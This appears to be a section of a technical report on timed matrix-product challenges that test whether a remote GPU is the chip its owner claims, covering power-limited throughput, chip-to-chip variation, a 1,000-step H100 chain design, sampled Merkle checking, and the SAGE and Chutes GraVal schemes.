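Chips fall well short of their peak rates even on large matrix products. For square BF16 matrices, *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* reports 450 to 533 trillion operations a second on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with a 400-watt power limit, and 1,518 to 1,672 trillion on a B200. If their peak rates are 835 trillion and 2,250 trillion, the H100 NVL ran at 54–64% of peak and the B200 at 67–74%.

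The chip's power limit causes much of the shortfall. According to *Joule is FLOP*, good routines keep the tensor cores busy for about 95% of clock cycles on large matrix products, but the chip then hits its power limit and lowers its clock speed. The running time is roughly the energy the product uses divided by the power limit. A B200 that has been idle can exceed its 1,000-watt limit for a few hundred milliseconds, and during that time it runs 13–21% faster than it can sustain.

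This boost probably inflates the B200 figures above. The CUDA Tile benchmark ran each product 60 times, including the warm-up, which takes a B200 only about 40 milliseconds at size 8,192. The rate of 1,672 trillion therefore probably comes from the boost period. If so, the sustained rate would be about 1,380 to 1,480 trillion, or 61–66% of the peak.

Power use also depends on the numbers in the matrices, as *Joule is FLOP* notes, so a verifier should calibrate the deadline with the same kind of random matrices it will use in the challenge.

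Other chips and formats show similar gaps. In *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026) tested Tenstorrent's Wormhole accelerator. With all 64 cores working at full precision, its clock fell to 57% of the nominal speed and it delivered about half its peak rate. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that 4-bit products on a B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, reached less than a third of the peak with one NVIDIA library and about half with another.

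The advertised peak isn't a strict limit either. NVIDIA's figure of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100 SXM corresponds to a clock of about 1,830 MHz, but Kuruppu and colleagues ran a memory test on these chips at 1,980 MHz. At that clock, the tensor cores could perform 1,070 trillion operations a second if they had enough power. To rule out an H100, a cautious verifier should therefore add 8% to its advertised rate.

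### Differences between honest chips

Two chips of the same model can run at different speeds. *ClusterBench* (2026) explains that small manufacturing differences change each chip's maximum speed and how much current it leaks, and power management turns these into differences in performance.

The largest set of measurements is in *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), which timed matrix products on more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips in Meta's data centres, from the V100 to the H200. The time for the same product varied by 1.6–14% from chip to chip, depending on the hardware and where it was installed. Over 1,000 runs of a product on one typical chip, the time varied by 1–6.5%. Heat was a major cause, and software temperature limits accounted for 76% of the recorded clock changes.

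*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites an earlier study of five GPU clusters, in which performance varied by 8% on average and 22% at most, but the slowest chips took up to 1.5 times as long as the median. Programs that did more arithmetic varied more, so a matrix challenge is close to the worst case.

A single chip can be very consistent under steady conditions. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026), 50 separate runs of the same product on one GPU had a standard deviation of at most 0.1% of the mean. The matrix shape mattered far more. Reducing one dimension from 4,096 to 3,096 cut the rate from 96 to 71 trillion operations a second, because the matrix no longer divided evenly into the blocks the chip works on. A verifier should therefore choose matrix sizes that suit the hardware.

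How tight the deadline can be also depends on the multiplication routine. An H100 SXM has 132 active processing units, called streaming multiprocessors. Kuruppu and colleagues found that only 120 of them can work at once when a routine groups them in fours or eights to share data. A product of size 8,192, cut into blocks of 128 × 128, then needs 35 rounds of work instead of 32. The prover may regain some of this time because sharing data saves power.

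Measuring each chip when its owner registers it would remove some of the uncertainty. *GEM* (2026) measured how quickly language models generated text on three kinds of accelerator, from Amazon, AMD and NVIDIA, and found that the same chips were fastest and slowest across different batch sizes. A verifier could therefore give each chip its own deadline. But an owner who lowered the chip's power limit during registration would get a looser deadline, so an inspector should supervise the measurement.

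### What a longer challenge can and can't fix

Variation in network delay matters less when the challenge is longer. A 50-millisecond variation is 5% of a one-second challenge but only 0.5% of a ten-second one. For the single product of size 32,768, which takes an H100 at least 71 milliseconds, the same variation would be 70%.

Differences in chip speed don't shrink this way. Let W be the number of operations, h the slowest honest chip's effective rate (including time for generating matrices and hashing) and f the cheater's best rate. If the network allowance is d seconds and the cheater has no network delay, then

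tightness = (W/h + d)/(W/f) = f/h + df/W

A longer challenge increases W and makes the second term small, but leaves f/h unchanged. An honest chip that takes 14% longer than usual on a short challenge also takes 14% longer on a long one. A better algorithm likewise saves the cheater the same share of the multiplication time, whatever the challenge's length.

Longer challenges reduce the effect of a short boost. A B200 that had been idle could run an entire 200-millisecond challenge at its boosted speed, while one that had been serving customers could not. The difference would nearly disappear in a ten-second challenge.

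### A chain of 1,000 products

One example chain, designed for an H100 SXM, has 1,000 products of size 8,192. The state starts as a random matrix expanded from the seed. As in the earlier chain, the prover alternates left and right multiplications and applies a scrambled-table lookup after each one, but it reduces the entries modulo 509 instead of 251.

The matrix entries lie between −254 and 254, so they don't fit in eight bits and the chip has to use its 16-bit units. Each sum has a standard deviation of about two million, so there is about a one-in-a-million chance that any of the 67 billion sums in the chain will exceed the exact range of 2<sup>24</sup>.

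The chain requires 1,000 × 2 × 8,192³ (about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>) operations, which would take an H100 1.11 seconds at its peak rate. The table is for an H100 assumed to reach 65% of that rate and to hash ten billion 64-byte blocks a second. The last column allows for a chip that runs 14% slower and for another 50 milliseconds of network delay.

| Part | Typical H100 | Slowest accepted H100 |
|---|---|---|
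| Generating the matrices | 0.21 s | 0.24 s |
| Multiplying | 1.71 s | 1.95 s |
| Hashing the states | 0.21 s | 0.24 s |
| Network | 0.05 s | 0.10 s |
| Total | 2.18 s | 2.53 s |

The table lookups would add a few per cent if the chip did them separately.

Suppose the owner has replaced the H100 with an A100, whose peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The A100 would take 3.52 seconds at that rate, or 2.99 seconds with the largest speedup reported for Strassen-like methods, about 18%. This assumes that it generates and hashes the matrices while multiplying, without taking extra time. The next table shows how the length of the chain affects the result.

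| Steps | Slowest accepted H100 | Fastest A100 | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 s | 0.30 s | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.53 s | 2.99 s | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 24.4 s | 29.9 s | 0.82 |

No deadline works for 100 steps, because the network allowance is too large a share of the time. With 1,000 steps, the slow H100 would meet a deadline of 2.6 seconds and the A100 would miss it. Using 10,000 steps would hardly improve the tightness.

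This margin depends on the assumptions. If the additions in three levels of Strassen's method took no time, the A100 would finish in 2.36 seconds and pass. To accept honest chips that take 1.5 times as long as usual, the verifier would need a deadline of about 3.3 seconds, which the A100 could meet with the 18% algorithm. The verifier therefore has to reject the slowest honest chips or inspect them in person. The deadline also doesn't exclude several chips working together. Two A100s in the same server could finish in about 1.9 seconds at their peak rates.

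An answer within 2.53 seconds shows only that the prover had a combined peak rate of at least about 370 trillion operations a second, or 37% of an H100's, so an owner could pass with half an H100's capacity. This minimum would rise to about 49% if each chip had its own deadline, with a 6.5% allowance for variation over time, and generated and hashed the matrices while its tensor cores multiplied. In practice, doing this work at the same time would help somewhat less, because the extra work uses energy and lowers the clock speed of a chip at its power limit.

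Telling a B200 from an H100 would be harder. If a B200 sustains 1,380 to 1,480 trillion operations a second and a slow one takes 14% longer, the slow one performs about 1,210 to 1,300 trillion a second. An H100 at its advertised peak with the 18% gain reaches the equivalent of 1,170 trillion. The tightness is 0.90 to 0.96 for the multiplication alone, so hashing and generation would have to overlap almost completely with the multiplication.

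### Checking the chain

By the deadline, the prover sends one 32-byte Merkle root for each state, or 32 kilobytes in total. The verifier then checks one random entry in each of the 1,000 steps.

The prover can keep the openings small by hashing each state in whole rows or whole columns. To check an entry, the verifier needs one column of the old state after a left multiplication, or one row after a right multiplication, so the prover hashes a state by columns if the next multiplication is from the left and by rows if it is from the right. Each opened row or column contains the entry that tests the previous step and supplies the input for testing the next one. Each opening is about 17 kilobytes, so the openings for the whole chain total 17 megabytes. With blocks of 32 × 32 entries, as in the earlier chain, they would total about 530 megabytes.

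The verifier generates one row or column of each random matrix and performs about 16 million operations for all 1,000 checks. With hashing, this takes a few hundredths of a second on one processor core. A made-up state passes the check on its link with probability 1 in 509.

A full check with Freivalds' method needs every state. At two bytes an entry, the states take up 134 gigabytes and would take 107 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit link. Two rounds modulo 509 have a soundness error of about 1 in 259,000. For the whole chain, they take 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations, or about 80 seconds on a core that performs ten billion a second. Generating the random matrices and hashing the states would each add 67 seconds at two gigabytes a second. The computing would take under four minutes in total, compared with more than 30 hours to repeat the chain on the same core. A verifier with its own H100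 could repeat the chain in about two seconds and compare the final hashes.

### Keeping the states or computing them again

The prover has to answer questions about any of the 1,000 states, which total 134 gigabytes, but an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A B200 has 179 gigabytes and could hold them all, though this would leave little room for a customer's model. Packing each entry into nine bits would reduce the total to 75 gigabytes, which would fit on an H100 but fill nearly all its memory.

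Moving the states to the host computer's memory would be possible but slow. If the connection carries 64 gigabytes a second, copying one state takes 2.1 milliseconds, about as long as one step of the chain. Any interruption in the copying would then delay the reply.

The simplest solution is to discard the states and compute them again. Once the verifier has chosen its positions, the prover reruns the chain from the seed and takes the required row or column, with its hashes, from each state as it is computed. This uses another two seconds of the chip's time but hardly any memory. It doesn't weaken the test, because the roots have already fixed every state and the timed part is over. Exact integer arithmetic ensures that the second run produces the same states as the first.

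Checkpoints are useful if the verifier may later ask about individual steps. Keeping every hundredth state takes 1.3 gigabytes, and the prover can then reach any state by recomputing at most 99 steps, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Checkpoints also let several chips recompute different parts of the chain at once. For a full check, the prover could send the states as it recomputes them, without storing all 134 gigabytes.

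### SAGE

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) achieved a much tighter deadline on an A100, but under easier conditions. It is designed to verify that a GPU is running unmodified code even if an attacker controls the computer's operating system. The verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the same machine. It sends a random challenge to the GPU, which computes a checksum over the checking program's own code. An attacker who changes the code has to produce the original checksum some other way, which should take extra instructions and therefore extra time.

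The honest program must leave no spare capacity on the chip. Ivanov and colleagues wrote their checksum loop in the A100's undocumented machine code. The loop runs on all 108 streaming multiprocessors, uses every register, and mixes shifts, multiplications and additions with memory reads at unpredictable addresses. NVIDIA's compiler produced a much slower version, which would have given an attacker plenty of spare time.

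The loop has 428 instructions and repeats 100,000 times per run. Over 100 runs, it took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds, and estimated that about 0.5% of honest runs would miss it. They then added one instruction that does nothing, and the loop took at least 0.4966 seconds. The tightness against this one-instruction change is therefore 0.9996.

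The gap is only 0.2 milliseconds, or 0.04% of the running time. It depends on the verifier knowing the exact chip and its clock speed, and on a local connection with a delay of about half a microsecond. If another A100 ran 1% slower, its running time would differ by about 25 times the gap. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the machine's owner is honest about the hardware and that attackers change only the software, which a verifier looking for smuggled chips can't assume.

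The margin was also measured on a version without self-modifying code. SAGE needs this code to stop an attacker from running altered code while computing the checksum over a clean copy. Adding it reduced the chip's utilization to 75% of peak, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use for hidden instructions. A longer version restored full utilization but took 12.4 seconds to run. Ivanov and colleagues give no attack timings for either protected version.

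SAGE's verifier can check the answer only by computing the same checksum on an ordinary processor. This took 21.6 seconds on an AMD processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one, 44 and 206 times as long as on the GPU. For the 12.4-second version, it took more than eight minutes on the AMD processor and 39 on the Intel. By contrast, the sampled check of the matrix chain takes a tiny fraction of the prover's time. SAGE's checksum also doesn't use the tensor cores, so it provides little evidence of whether an A100 can still run AI workloads at full speed.

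To rule out chips elsewhere, Ivanov and colleagues rely on network delay. A remote GPU that needs several milliseconds to receive the challenge and return the checksum will miss a deadline with a 0.2-millisecond margin, unless it computes fast enough to make up the difference. They propose keeping the computation too short for that to be possible. A verifier across a network can't do this, because it needs a long computation to make variation in the network delay unimportant.

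### Chutes' GraVal

Chutes, a commercial platform that runs AI models on GPUs owned by anonymous operators, used timed matrix products to stop operators from claiming better chips than they owned. It describes its test, GraVal, as a "Proof of Consecutive VRAM Work", where VRAM is the GPU's own memory. The GPU performs a series of matrix multiplications and returns diagonal slices of the matrices instead of the full results, which reduces the data sent. Chutes says the time taken and the pattern of memory access show how fast the chip is and how much memory it has. The test also helps create an encryption key from the GPU's identification number and a random challenge.

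Chutes calls the slices a cryptographic proof that the full multiplication took place, but its description doesn't establish this. If a slice is the diagonal of AB, the prover can compute it with one row-by-column product per entry, which takes about 2n² operations instead of 2n³. If each full product is an input to the next multiplication, the prover can skip most of the work only in the last multiplication. The code is closed, so outsiders can't tell which case applies or whether GraVal has some other protection.

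GraVal uses clBLAS, a library that works on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. clBLAS predates tensor cores, so the test probably times the general-purpose units. Timing those units may be enough to distinguish a consumer card from a data-centre chip, but it would not show that the tensor cores work.

In December 2025, Chutes' *Confidential Compute for AI Inference* still listed GraVal among its standard checks, alongside a newer mode that uses Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's protected connection between processor and GPU. Agar later announced in *Please excuse our absence from Proof of Talk in Paris* that the whole platform had moved to this kind of secure hardware and that the validator, which checks the operators' machines, no longer needed GPUs. Agar doesn't say what happened to GraVal.

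In *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Agar gives privacy as the reason for the move to secure hardware, since customers have no reason to trust the operators of the machines that process their data. A timed matrix product can't keep that data private, however accurate the timing is, so the move doesn't show that the timing test failed.

Chutes' descriptions of GraVal don't give its running times, its deadlines, or how often honest chips failed or weaker ones passed. No independent test of it appears to be public. GraVal's use in a commercial service shows only that an operator found timed matrix tests practical enough to deploy.
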